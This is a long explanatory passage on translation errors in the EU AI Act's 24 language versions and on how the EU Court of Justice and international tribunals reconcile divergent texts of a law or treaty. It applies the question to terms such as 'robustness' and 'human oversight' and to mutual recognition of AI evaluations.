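| Typographical | French, Article 10(2) | *du systèmes* ("of the systems", with a singular article) | *du système* ("of the system") |
| Typographical | Dutch, Article 73 | Two paragraphs numbered 11 | Paragraphs 10 and 11 |
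| Terminological | Spanish, Article 3(60), deepfakes | *ultrasuplantación* ("ultra-impersonation") | *ultrafalsificación* ("ultra-falsification") |
| Terminological | Slovenian, Article 51, benchmarks | *merila uspešnosti* ("measures of success") | *referenčne vrednosti* ("reference values") |
| Terminological | Slovenian, recitals 111 and 112, high-impact capabilities | *z visoko učinkovitostjo* ("with high efficiency") | *z velikim vplivom* ("with great impact") |
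| Terminological | Hungarian, Article 3(49) | *súlyos váratlan esemény* ("serious unexpected event") | *súlyos incidens* ("serious incident") |
| Duty-changing | German, Article 3(40) | *sofern es sich um* ("provided that it is") | *sofern es sich nicht um* ("provided that it is not") |
| Duty-changing | German, Article 111(2) | *Betreiber* ("deployers") | *Akteure* ("operators") |
| Duty-changing | Dutch, recital 19 | *vallen onder* ("fall within") | *vallen niet onder* ("do not fall within") |
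| Duty-changing | Czech, Article 19(1) | *Uživatelé* ("users") | *Poskytovatelé* ("providers") |
| Duty-changing | Swedish, Article 3(3) | *har* ("has") | *låter utveckla* ("has developed") |
| Duty-changing | Slovenian, Article 17(1)(b) | *razvoj* ("development") | *zasnovo* ("design") |

### A threshold of 1,025 operations

The September draft corrects the computing threshold for general-purpose models in Article 51(2), which is 10²⁵ operations, in three languages. The Irish version had "10^25", with a caret instead of a raised exponent, but the value was right.

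The Slovak and Swedish versions probably gave the wrong threshold. Their corrections keep every word and digit of the sentence, so they can only have changed the position of the "25". Without the raised exponent, 10²⁵ operations becomes 1,025. A laptop does that many in less than a millionth of a second, so every general-purpose model would be above the threshold.

This typographical error greatly changes the text's literal meaning, but it's unlikely to have misled anyone who knew the subject. It could, however, mislead software that extracts thresholds from legal texts.

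### Wrong terms

A misleading term does little harm when the Act defines it properly. The Spanish term *ultrasuplantación* suggests that a deepfake must impersonate someone, but its definition already covered objects, places and events. The duty to disclose a fake video of a burning bridge, for example, was therefore the same before and after the correction.

The Hungarian change could have mattered more. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Suppose a provider's risk assessment predicts that tired nurses will misread the colours on a triage screen, and a patient is later harmed that way. The program worked as designed, and the provider expected the event. Under the old Hungarian wording, the provider could have argued that it didn't have to report the event, while a competitor in Vienna would have had to. The argument would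 have failed for a malfunction, because the definition listed malfunctions separately.

In Slovenian, the old term for high-impact capabilities could have led an evaluator to look for efficiency instead. A small model that needs little computing power to run on a phone is highly efficient, but the Act is concerned with the most advanced models. In a draft, the Council of the European Union replaced the term in two recitals and an annex, but also rewrote a sentence of recital 111 using the old term. If an editor replaces the term before inserting the new sentence, the old term will reappear in the recital.

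The new Slovenian word for "benchmarks", which means "reference values", isn't a perfect match either. AI researchers usually use "benchmark" to mean a whole test, including its tasks and scoring rules. A reference value is more like a number to compare a score with. A Slovenian reader could therefore think Article 51 is only about pass marks, when it is also about test methods.

Some of the corrections are subtle. In the Spanish definition of an AI system, the Council of the European Union changed the verb for "may" from the indicative *puede* to the subjunctive *pueda*. In the Lithuanian definition, what the system infers from changed from "input data" to "inputs". It is hard to think of a program that would count as AI under only one of the Lithuanian wordings.

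### Errors that moved or reversed a duty

The most serious mistake was in the German definition of a biometric categorisation system, which assigns people to categories based on their faces, voices or other biometric data. The Act excludes a system if it is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. This might exclude an online shop's filter that shows customers how glasses would look on them. Because the German text lacked *nicht* ("not"), it included only the systems that the Act meant to exclude. Read literally, it covered such a filter but not a camera that sorts pedestrians by ethnicity.

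The Act's prohibition on some biometric categorisation has applied since 2 February 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union published the word missing from the German definition on 9 October 2025, so that definition was wrong for the first eight months of the ban.

The Dutch recital also lacked "not", but the omission was much easier to spot. Recitals explain a law's articles and are not themselves binding. This one deals with publicly accessible spaces, where the Act restricts live facial recognition by the police. The Dutch text included online spaces "because they are not physical spaces", so a reader could tell from the reason that something was missing.

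The German version of Article 111(2) exempted too few companies. The article exempts high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but the German text mentioned only *Betreiber*, the Act's German word for deployers. A company in Munich that sold a hiring program could have concluded that it had to bring an old product up to standard, while a rival in Dublin, reading the English version, would have known that it didn't. The mistake probably arose because *Betreiber* is a good translation of "operator" in ordinary German.

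The Czech text put the duty to keep a system's automatic logs on "users". The Council's March draft puts it on providers, as the English text does. The mistake would have been hard to notice, because the sentence made sense and Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty. In the hiring example, a Czech assessor might have asked only the bank for its logs, and not the company that built the program. The high-risk duties have not started yet, so there is still time to fix this before it affects an assessment.

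The English definition of a provider covers a company that develops an AI system, or "has" one "developed", and puts it on the market. The Swedish definition omitted "developed" after "has", so it could be read as making an importer a provider, with much heavier duties, even though the importer neither built nor commissioned the system.

The Slovenian version of Article 17(1)(b) required procedures for developing a system and controlling its quality, when it should have required procedures for designing the system and verifying the design. Point (c) already covers development and quality control, so the Slovenian version repeated that requirement and omitted the one on design. An auditor who based a checklist on it would not have included the design procedures.

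Article 49(3) requires public bodies to register before they use certain high-risk systems. The Slovenian text needed only one extra word, *ali* ("or"). Without it, the list of these bodies could be read as covering only those "of the Union", which would have left out national ministries and town councils.

Most of these sentences were grammatical and plausible, so someone who read only that version had little reason to doubt them. The legal scholar Van der Jeught argues from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice that people can't place absolute trust in a single version read in isolation, and so in practice have a duty to compare versions. That duty is heavy for a small company. The Court decides which reading prevails, and its *On Air Media* ruling deals with people who relied on a faulty version.

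### "Accuracy" and "robustness" in translation

None of the four drafts changes the words for accuracy or robustness in Article 15, the basis for most of the testing a foreign laboratory might do. The 24 versions may agree on these words, or they may differ in ways that nobody considered mistakes.

*Do Differences in the Language Versions of the AI Act* (Adrian, Dang, Evert and colleagues, Jusletter IT, March 2025) examines these two words. This corpus study, prepared for the legal informatics symposium IRIS 2025, systematically compares the wording of the official versions and asks whether the differences affect technical requirements and legal assessments. The abstract says consistency is difficult because the text is so long, with about 80,000 words in the German version alone, but it doesn't report a result.

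The Spanish version of Article 15 translates "accuracy" as *precisión*. This is a normal translation, and a Spanish lawyer would probably understand it as intended. But in machine learning, *precisión* also refers to a different measure, "precision" in English, which is the share of a program's positive predictions that are correct.

With clear photographs, the skin program finds 90 cancers and raises 65 false alarms, so its precision is 58% (90 out of 155), although its accuracy is 92.5%. If the pass mark were 90%, an engineer in Madrid who took *precisión* in the technical sense would fail a program that a colleague in Dublin passed. A correction is unlikely to prevent this, because the translation isn't wrong.

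### What the corrections leave out

A mistake is corrected only if someone notices and reports it, so the corrections don't show how many errors remain. The 24 versions together have nearly two million words, if the others are about as long as the German. A language may be missing from the four drafts because its translators did well or because fewer people have checked their work. Slovenian appears in two drafts, which may reflect careful checking. Even the corrected Slovak sentence about the computing threshold still has a feminine adjective with a masculine noun.

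Corrections are also a poor guide to how much harm an error did. They contain the old and new wording but no record of whether a company redesigned a product or an authority dropped a case because of the old wording.

### A law in 24 languages and standards in three

The European standards that support the Act have only three official versions, in English, French and German. A national standards body can translate a standard into its own language, and the translation has the same status once the body has notified the European standards organisations. Until then, an assessor in Slovenia may have to read the law in Slovenian and the test method in English.

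Having three texts instead of 24 helps in one way, because there are fewer chances for a test method or a pass mark to change in translation. A standard can also make up for an error in one language version of the law. If a Slovenian provider had followed an English standard that covered all of Article 17, it would have documented its design procedures, even though the Slovenian version of the article didn't mention them.

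The standard is hard to match to the legal requirements it covers because those requirements exist in 24 wordings. An assessor who finds "benchmark" in an English standard and *referenčne vrednosti* ("reference values") in the Slovenian version of the Act has to decide whether they mean the same thing. A glossary would record that decision, but someone would still have to check that a benchmark, meaning a whole test, is close enough to a reference value for the purpose.

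Foreign assessment bodies will probably work from the English text of both the law and the standards. This is sensible because the four drafts report no faults in the English, but the English version doesn't legally outrank the others. A certificate would be easier to check if it named the language version the assessor used and the date of the latest correction included in that version.

The Digital Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026, and the Official Journal lists it in the same 24 languages. The September 2025 draft came 14 months after the EU published the original Act. At that pace, similar mistakes in the new passages, including the narrower definition of a safety component, might not be found until autumn 2027, shortly before the first duties for high-risk systems begin.

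## How does the EU's court give a legal word one meaning?

Corrections fix only the translation errors that someone reports, and courts have to deal with the rest. A judge in any of the 27 member states who is unsure what an EU law means can pause the case and ask the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Lawyers call this a reference for a preliminary ruling. The Court explains the law, and the national judge uses the explanation to decide the case. In *A Constructive Dialogue*, the Court's president, Lenaerts (2026), writes that the answer also has authority in every other case in the EU about the same rule.

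If the Court ruled on the meaning of "human oversight", assessors in Prague and Dublin would both have to use that meaning, even if the Czech and English versions of the AI Act seemed to differ.

### From many versions to one meaning

The Court first checks whether the law leaves a word's meaning to the member states. If it doesn't, the word is an autonomous concept, with one meaning across the EU. *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law* (Van der Jeught, 2025) traces the idea to *Unger*, a 1964 case about who counted as a wage-earner under the social security rules for migrant workers. If each country could define the term, it could remove a migrant's protection by changing the definition. The Court gave the rule its standard form in *Ekro* (1984), a Dutch dispute over export payments for beef. If a provision makes no express reference to national law, its terms must normally have an independent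 and uniform meaning, which depends on the provision's context and purpose.

The word "normally" allows exceptions, and some laws explicitly refer to national law. For example, the AI Act requires two people to check a face match, but national law can exempt some police and border work. France and Poland may therefore apply that rule differently without either misreading it.

The Court then compares the language versions. It first settled a conflict between them in *Van der Vecht* (1967). A Dutch worker had been injured in a bus accident on his way to a job in Belgium, and the Dutch wording suggested that Dutch insurance law didn't cover him. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, wanted to follow the French text because the preparatory documents were in French. The Court instead relied on the French, German and Italian versions together.

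In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court said that all the language versions are equally authentic and that interpreting EU law involves comparing them. It added that a term can have different meanings in EU law and national law even when the language versions fully agree.

Comparing the language versions of a law may show that they disagree without showing which is right. In *Bouchereau* (1977), a London court was considering whether to recommend the deportation of a Frenchman convicted of possessing drugs. EU law limited the "measures" a country could take against citizens of other member states, and it wasn't clear whether a recommendation was a measure. The versions used their terms too inconsistently to settle this. The Court held that when versions diverge, the rules must be interpreted by their purpose and general scheme. The rules protected people's right to live in another member state, and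 a recommendation could affect that right, so it counted as a measure.

The EU could avoid much of this work by giving priority to the English text, since officials draft most laws in English. But with English alone, many people would have to obey laws they couldn't read. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its book on multilingualism, cites an estimate that communicating only in English would reach between 13% and 45% of adults in the EU. Using all the official languages reaches at least 97%.

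*CILFIT* also required the highest national courts to refer a question unless the Court had already answered it or the answer left no reasonable doubt. Read strictly, this meant comparing every language version before finding no doubt. Advocate General Michal Bobek later remarked that the system worked because "no one in fact applies Cilfit". In *Consorzio* (2021), the Court accepted that these judges don't have to examine every version, but said they must bear in mind the differences they know about, particularly those the parties have pointed out. So the double meaning of *precisión* in the Spanish version of the AI Act may cause no difficulty in court until a lawyer notices it.

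### What is "meaningful information"?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this method to an automated decision. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had told her little more than that it weighted certain data about her equally. It had also given her a score suggesting that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" information had to contain.

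The versions of the law emphasised different things:

| Versions | Word | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| French, Dutch, Portuguese | *utiles*, *nuttige*, *úteis* | Useful |
| Romanian | *pertinente* | Relevant |
| Spanish, Polish | *significativa*, *istotne* | Important |
| German, English | *aussagekräftig*, *meaningful* | Easy to understand, and of some value |

The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so it didn't have to choose between them. It did the same with "logic", where the Czech version uses a word meaning "procedure" and the Polish version uses one meaning "principles". It concluded from the wording alone that the customer's right covered all relevant information about the procedure and principles used to reach the result.

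The context added a limit, because another article of the same law requires information to be concise and intelligible. The purpose supported the same limit, since people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The Court therefore held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested telling people how far different data about them would have changed the result (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025). The tester who added a driving licence to rejected job applications and reran the hiring program produced this kind of explanation.

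Combining the versions works only when all the meanings can be true together, as with information that is both useful and easy to understand. It can't work if one version refers to companies over three years old and another to companies under three. Combining them also tends to widen a duty, because each version may add something the others lack.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong translation?

The *On Air Media* case began in Romania, where two companies each received a pandemic subsidy of about €1,945 in 2020. Companies already in difficulty weren't eligible. The EU's definition of "in difficulty" exempted small firms less than three years old, but the Romanian version exempted firms at least three years old. The two companies were 13 and 18 years old, so they qualified under the Romanian text. The Commission corrected the text in 2021, and Romania asked for the money back.

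*The duty to compare language versions of EU law* (Van der Jeught, 2026) reports that on 9 October 2025 the Court ruled that the correction applied from the day the original law took effect, because otherwise two incompatible versions would have been valid for more than six years. But the companies could keep their subsidies, because the Romanian text was clear, the government had awarded the subsidies on that basis, and the Commission had approved the scheme. The Court said nobody could criticise the companies for failing to check other versions when nothing in their own seemed doubtful.

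Other people who relied on their own version did worse:

| Case | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Skoma-Lux* (2007) | The EU hadn't officially published the rules in Czech | Czech authorities couldn't enforce them against a wine importer |
| *Endendijk* (2008) | The Dutch text on tying up calves mentioned only chains, and a farmer used rope | The farmer was guilty, but the Dutch judge imposed no penalty |
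| *Heuschen & Schrouff* (2008) | The Dutch customs rule on rice paper differed from other versions | The importer had to pay |
| *On Air Media* (2025) | The Romanian text was clear but wrong, and the Commission later corrected it | The companies kept their subsidies |

Van der Jeught, who works at the Court but writes in a personal capacity, finds these results hard to reconcile. The Dutch text was arguably as clear to the farmer as the Romanian one was to the companies. He concludes that the de facto duty to compare language versions shouldn't exist. He would have the Court keep a single meaning for everyone, while national judges spared people who had relied on their own version in good faith. The judge in the calf case did roughly this. The prosecutor asked for a €250 fine, but the judge saw no point in punishing a conscientious farmer whose case had helped clarify the law.

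Other scholars are less worried. Van der Jeught summarizes Elina Paunio, Jérémie Van Meerbeeck and others as arguing that no law is fully predictable in any language, and that trust in the Court leads to an acceptable solution for all the versions. This is a good reply to the claim that 24 texts can never have one meaning, but it was less useful to the farmer, who had to tie up his calves before the Court had ruled.

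Leniency seems right for the AI Act too, where fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A company that relied on the German text before its missing "not" was restored would have a fair argument against a fine, although, unlike the Romanian companies, it might not have a government decision and the Commission's approval to support it. Professional assessors should expect less leniency, because in the rice paper case the Court stressed the importer's experience and its duty to make enquiries.

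Good faith can protect a company from a penalty, but if a translation error led an assessor to test the wrong thing, a foreign regulator would still need the right test.

### Can the Court interpret a technical standard?

Private organisations write the harmonised standards, but in *James Elliott* (2016) the Court held that it can interpret them, as it does laws. A builder had sued its stone supplier after the stone beneath a Dublin youth centre swelled and damaged the building. The contract required stone that met an Irish standard, which was based on a European harmonised one.

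The Court treated the European standard as part of EU law mainly because the Commission had requested it and supervised its development under an EU directive, and because the standard's legal effects depended on the Commission publishing its reference in the Official Journal.

By that reasoning, the Court could already interpret EN 18286, the quality management standard, but not yet the drafts on robustness and human oversight.

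In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of three standards on toy safety and one on testing coated objects for nickel, and the Commission had refused, partly to protect copyright. The Court annulled the refusal because harmonised standards are part of EU law, and the public interest in reading the law outweighed the reasons for secrecy. It didn't decide whether standards lose their copyright. The EU's access law gives a right to documents only to EU citizens and people and organisations based in the EU, so a regulator in Seoul might still have to buy a copy or ask the Commission for one as a favour.

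*James Elliott* could also complicate mutual recognition. If the European standards organisations adopt an international standard word for word and the Commission cites it, the Court could interpret the text in light of the AI Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A laboratory in Seoul using the same international standard would not have to follow that interpretation, so it could apply the same text differently from a laboratory in the EU.

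### "Robustness" and "human oversight" under this method

Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't refer to national law for the meaning of "robustness", and Article 3 doesn't define it. The Court would therefore look for an EU-wide meaning. Comparing the language versions would probably help little, because none of the words used in German (*Robustheit*), French (*robustesse*) and Spanish (*solidez*, "solidity") shows whether a robust system has to withstand deliberate attacks.

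The context is more useful. Nolte and colleagues assigned attacks to cybersecurity because of the structure of Article 15, and recitals 75 and 76 make a similar division. But recital 27, which summarises the ethical principles behind the Act, puts resistance to some kinds of tampering under "technical robustness and safety".

The Court would probably follow Nolte and colleagues' reading, because articles, unlike recitals, are binding, and the two recitals closest to Article 15 support that reading. The skin program, which failed only the attack test, would be unlikely to satisfy Article 15 under either reading, since the article requires both robustness and cybersecurity. The choice of reading would matter more for the presumption of conformity, because it would affect which standard has to cover attacks.

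The Court could also reject some tests because of the Act's purpose. For example, it might hold that a good average isn't enough if the program works badly for patients with darker skin. It is much less likely to decide that a loss of 5 percentage points is acceptable, or to list the kinds of blur that a laboratory must test, because Article 15 gives no such details.

The versions differ more on "human oversight". The German *Aufsicht* and the Spanish *supervisión* mean supervision, while the French *contrôle* can mean checking or control. If the Court combined them, as it did with "meaningful information", an overseer would have to watch the system and be able to check and change what it does. Article 14 supports this reading because it lists the ability to override or stop a system. A bank director who only answers for the results at the end of the year would then probably not meet the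 requirement.

The Court would find it harder to decide whether a recruiter must approve every rejection. Article 14 is flexible, so the Court might well require approval for some programs but not others. The text also doesn't specify how many of a program's mistakes a recruiter has to catch.

### The first questions about the AI Act

The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria has referred two cases involving the Act to the EU's court. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that they were, as far as he knew, the first cases before any EU court to rely directly on the Act's main provisions.

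One case began when a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that the customer replied that the company's billing software made automated decisions covered by Article 86, the right to an explanation. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, seven of which cite the AI Act. Among other things, the Bulgarian judge asks whether a court can demand the software's source code. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, source code alone would be a poor explanation for a customer, but a judge might still need it to check whether the explanation was true. Article 86 may not apply, though, because billing software isn't obviously on the high-risk list.

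The Court can also reject a national court's request without interpreting any word. In July 2025, the Sofia court sent another request in a dispute between the same two parties. The Court rejected it that December because it contained too little information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

The other AI Act case is closer to evaluators' concerns. In a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, an expert used software to prepare a report for the court. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes what appears to be the same software as a program that simulates road accidents from data the expert enters. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending and reproduces ten questions, including whether such software is a "high-risk AI system" and whether the expert meets the human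 oversight requirement by reviewing the result and adjusting the program's default settings to the facts.

The high-risk list includes AI that helps a judicial authority to research facts or apply the law. EU Law Radar points out that an expert isn't a judicial authority, so on a literal reading the list doesn't cover software the expert uses. But in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision, even though a bank formally makes the final one, if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, the expert's software could be high-risk if the judge relies heavily on its output.

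Smith thought that neither case could yet succeed on Article 86. The Sofia court asks whether it may refer questions about parts of a law that don't apply yet, so the Court could decline to interpret them. If the Court answers, the EU's first ruling on human oversight under the Act may come from a dispute over an expert's report. None of the 27 questions in the two references mentions robustness.

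### Limits of a ruling

The Court can't choose which words to define because, as Lenaerts explains, it depends on national courts to send it questions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) shows 580 references in 2025, 110 of them from Italy and none from Cyprus. Italy's total was high largely because of questions about asylum. A developer that disagrees with an assessor about robustness may find it cheaper to improve the program than to go to court, in which case no judge will interpret the word.

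Rulings also take a long time, an average of 16.9 months for references that the Court completed in 2025. *Dun & Bradstreet* took almost three years, including 14 months when the Court paused it to wait for *SCHUFA*. Urgent references took 3.4 months on average, according to the Court's *Judicial activities*, but that procedure is for matters such as asylum and child abduction. If a national court asked about robustness on 2 December 2027, the day the first high-risk duties begin, and waited the average time, it would get an answer in spring 2029, when the developer might already have replaced the model several times.

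The Court's answer is itself partly a product of translation. Domingues (2017), in *The multilingual jurisprudence of the Court of Justice*, explains that the judges deliberate and draft in French, but only the text in the language of the case is authentic. A ruling on the Bulgarian expert's software would be authentic only in Bulgarian, and an assessor in Dublin would read a translation. A ruling still leaves less room for conflict between language versions than the Act, which has 24 authentic texts.

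The national court must still apply even a clear ruling to the evidence. In *James Elliott*, the parties disagreed about which tests could prove that the stone was faulty. The Court held that the European standard didn't bind an Irish court on that point in a contract dispute. Judges in an AI case could likewise agree on what "robustness" means and still have to choose between the results of two laboratories that had tested with different photographs.

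Regulators outside the EU are free to ignore the Court's definition, but foreign assessment bodies working under an Article 39 agreement would need to follow the Court's interpretation of the EU requirements. A Korean judge who was unsure about a term couldn't ask the Court what it meant unless an international agreement allowed it. The Brexit withdrawal agreement still lets British courts refer some questions, and one of the 580 references in 2025 came from the High Court in London. A country that wanted the same arrangement for AI would have to accept the Court's answers.

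## How are treaty texts in several languages reconciled?

If the EU and South Korea agreed to accept each other's AI evaluations, they would probably sign the agreement in Korean as well as in the EU's languages. A Korean judge and the EU's court could then read different texts of the same agreement. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how countries make, interpret and end treaties, sets the rules for differences between a treaty's texts. International courts regard Article 33 as customary law, so it also binds countries that never joined the convention.

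### What Article 33 requires

Countries authenticate a treaty by formally confirming its final text, which they can do in several languages. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, each authenticated text has equal authority unless the treaty or the parties give one priority. Any other translation is authentic only if the treaty or the parties make it so.

The interpreter presumes that a term means the same in every authentic text. If a comparison shows a difference, the interpreter first applies the normal rules in Articles 31 and 32, considering the term's ordinary meaning, its context, the treaty's purpose and, if necessary, the drafting records. If the difference remains, the interpreter must adopt "the meaning which best reconciles the texts", taking the treaty's purpose into account. The EU's court works in much the same way.

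*The interpretation of multilingual tax treaties* (Arginelli, 2013) reproduces an early draft of the article, written in 1964 by the British lawyer Humphrey Waldock. Under this draft, interpreters would have had to adopt any meaning common to all the texts and prefer a clear text to an obscure one. The final article has neither rule, which gives judges more freedom but makes the result harder to predict.

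Scholars also disagree about when interpreters must compare the texts. Some think they need to only if the text at hand is unclear, while others would always compare them all. Hansen-Lohrey (2025), in *Reconciling Divergent Meanings in the Interpretation of Multilingual Treaties*, suggests consulting two or three texts in routine cases, and all of them if a term is vague or a country's duty depends on it. "Robustness" would meet both conditions. In practice, tribunals often favour the clearest text or the language they know best, according to *Article 37*, an online commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention.

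Hansen-Lohrey proposes that interpreters first look for a meaning that all the texts share. If there isn't one, they may adjust the meanings to bring them closer together, as far as the treaty's purpose allows, and choose one text over another only as a last resort. Hansen-Lohrey applies this to Africa's 1969 refugee convention, which protects people fleeing serious disturbances of "public order". The English term mainly covers peace and security. The French *ordre public* also covers the protection of individual rights, and the Arabic term adds public morality. The English term can be broadened to include rights, because the convention exists to protect people, but the Arabic term can't exclude morality without becoming a different term. Hansen-Lohrey therefore chooses the meaning that the English and French can share. Under that meaning, a family fleeing a regime like apartheid South Africa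 could qualify even if there was no unrest.

### "Ought" or "must"?

Arizona sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death without promptly telling them that they could ask the German consulate for help. Arizona had already executed Karl when Germany sued the United States at the UN's main court in The Hague. On 3 March 1999, the court ordered that the United States should take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter alive until the case was over. The US government forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without comment, and Arizona executed Walter.

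Whether the United States had broken the law depended on Article 41 of the court's Statute, which has equally authentic English and French texts. The English text lets the court "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", and later calls them "measures suggested". The French text uses *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The United States argued that the drafters would have written "order" and "must" if they had wanted the measures to be binding. It added that governments could sensibly accept binding final judgments but want the court to have a weaker power until then.

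The International Court of Justice (2001) noted that French was the original language of Article 41, but settled the matter by considering the Statute's purpose. It did so under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, although the United States had not joined the Convention. The Statute exists so that the court can settle disputes by binding decisions, and the court can't do this properly if one side destroys the rights in dispute before the judgment. The judges therefore concluded that orders under Article 41 must be binding and that the United States had not complied. The court had never ruled this before, according to its press release *The Court finds that the United States has breached its obligations* (2001).

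The drafting records were harder to reconcile with the view that the court's measures are binding. In 1920 the Brazilian jurist Raul Fernandes twice proposed that the court should be able to "order" measures, and both times the drafters chose a softer verb because the court could not enforce its decisions. The judges replied that an order can be binding even if nobody can enforce it. This is true, but the drafters may well have rejected "order" because they wanted something weaker.

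The judges were also ruling on their own power. In *Determining Indeterminacy*, Martino sees the case as an example of the court using Article 33 to establish its own legitimacy. A different court might have given more weight to the English wording.

### Depreciation or devaluation?

In 1930 Germany issued bonds in several currencies under the Young Plan, a scheme for paying its First World War reparations. Germany later failed to pay in full, and a 1953 agreement settled what it still owed. One clause protected bondholders against changes in exchange rates by basing payments on "the least depreciated currency". The French text used *devise la moins dépréciée* and the German used *Währung mit der geringsten Abwertung*.

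Germany raised the official value of the mark in 1961 and 1969. Belgium, France, Switzerland, Britain and the United States argued that their bondholders were now owed more. "Depreciation" can mean any loss of value, including a loss relative to a currency that has risen, but the German word *Abwertung* usually means devaluation, a government's decision to lower its currency's official rate.

As a simplified example, suppose a Swiss bondholder was due 1,000 francs when a mark was worth one franc, and Germany then raised the mark to 1.10 francs. The payment would rise to 1,100 francs under the creditors' reading, because the franc had depreciated against the mark. It would stay at 1,000 francs under Germany's reading, because no government had devalued the franc.

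The five governments filed their claims in May 1971, and the tribunal ruled for Germany nine years later. In *The Kingdom of Belgium, the French Republic, The Swiss Confederation* (1980), it gave all three texts equal authority, even though the drafters had worked almost entirely in English. It accepted that the terms were vague and that the German text probably differed from the other two. The English and French words were broad enough to include devaluation, while the German word was too narrow to include every relative loss of value. As Hansen-Lohrey explains, the tribunal chose the German meaning because all three texts could carry it, and added that this meaning also best fitted the agreement's purpose.

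The result of the Young Loan arbitration was far from obvious, since arbitrators with the same texts and the same rules of interpretation disagreed about it. The decision takes up 47 pages and the dissent another 35, according to the notes in *Value maintenance in the Young Loan Arbitration* (1983).

### Are standing trees "goods"?

Canadian provinces let companies cut trees on public land for a fee. The United States considered the fee so low that it amounted to a subsidy, and charged extra duties on Canadian lumber to offset it. Under the WTO's agreement on subsidies, a government's provision of "goods or services other than general infrastructure" can count as a subsidy. Canada replied that "goods" meant items that could be traded and given a customs classification, which excluded standing trees.

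The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, began its interpretation of "goods" with English dictionaries. One limited the word mainly to movable property, while another included possessions in general. The French text uses *biens* and the Spanish text uses *bienes*, both of which include immovable property such as land. The judges presumed that all three words had the same meaning and looked for one that would give effect to them all. They concluded that "goods" included trees that could be separated from the land.

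The presumption alone might not have been enough, since *biens* and *bienes* cover movable items too. The judges found more support in the context and purpose. The clause explicitly excepts general infrastructure, which would be odd if "goods" covered only things that can cross a border. The narrow reading would also have let governments avoid the subsidy rules by providing trees instead of money.

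The tribunal in the Young Loan case adopted a narrow meaning, while the Appellate Body adopted a broad one. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on Article 33 always to produce the strictest definition, or always the most lenient.

Canada also argued that under property law, standing trees were not personal property. The Appellate Body answered that national legal categories could not determine the meaning of a WTO term, because the same tree would then be "goods" in one country but not in another. By the same reasoning, a program wouldn't be "high-risk" under an international agreement just because it was on the EU's list, unless the agreement referred to that list.

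The ruling on "goods" didn't settle whether the trees were underpriced. A subsidy must also give the recipient a benefit, which depends on what price the provinces should have charged. Similarly, a ruling on the meaning of "robustness" wouldn't settle what score an AI system needs to pass.

### What the three tribunals had

| | Binding text | Purpose | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LaGrand* | The court's Statute | Settling disputes by binding decisions | Both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction over disputes about the consular treaty |
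| Young Loan | The 1953 debt agreement | A settlement reasonable for Germany and fair to its creditors | The agreement gave the tribunal exclusive power to interpret it |
| *Softwood Lumber IV* | The WTO's subsidy agreement | Stronger rules on subsidies and on the duties that countries charge in response | Canada and the United States were WTO members |
| AI institutes with a non-binding joint statement | None | Perhaps a stated aim | None |

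Some of the purposes in the table were harder to find than others. The 1953 agreement describes its own terms as reasonable and equitable, but the judges in *LaGrand* inferred the Statute's purpose from what it lets the court do, and the Appellate Body took the purpose from one of its own earlier reports. Judges interpreting an AI agreement with a vague preamble would similarly have to choose where to look for its purpose.

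Suppose the AI institutes in countries A and B publish a joint statement, in two languages, promising to rely on each other's findings that a system is "robust". A's institute tests the skin program against blur and a new camera, and passes it. B's institute counts resistance to attacks as part of robustness, so it rejects the result. Neither institute has broken a legal duty. The statement isn't a treaty, so Article 33 doesn't apply, and no judge can choose between the two meanings.

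The institutes could still use Article 33's method to look for a common meaning themselves. Martino accepts that the article offers a framework for such discussions outside court, but argues that its flexibility, which helps a neutral judge, makes it harder for parties who already disagree to reach agreement. A would point to the aim of avoiding duplicate tests, and B to the aim of keeping patients safe.

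The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is a binding text that already covers some AI evaluations. A WTO panel could interpret its Article 6.1, on accepting foreign conformity assessments "whenever possible". The panel might compare the language versions less thoroughly than in the lumber case. Condon, in *Plurilingual Interpretation in WTO Panel and Appellate Body Reports*, finds that WTO practice departs significantly from Article 33 of the Vienna Convention.

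### What an AI recognition agreement would need

The simplest safeguard is a governing text, which prevails if the other texts differ. Arginelli notes that two countries signing a tax treaty often add one in a third language. Korea and the EU could use English, although it is also an official EU language. They would need to specify whether the English text prevails as soon as someone notices a difference or only after the normal rules of interpretation have failed to resolve it, because tribunals have taken both approaches.

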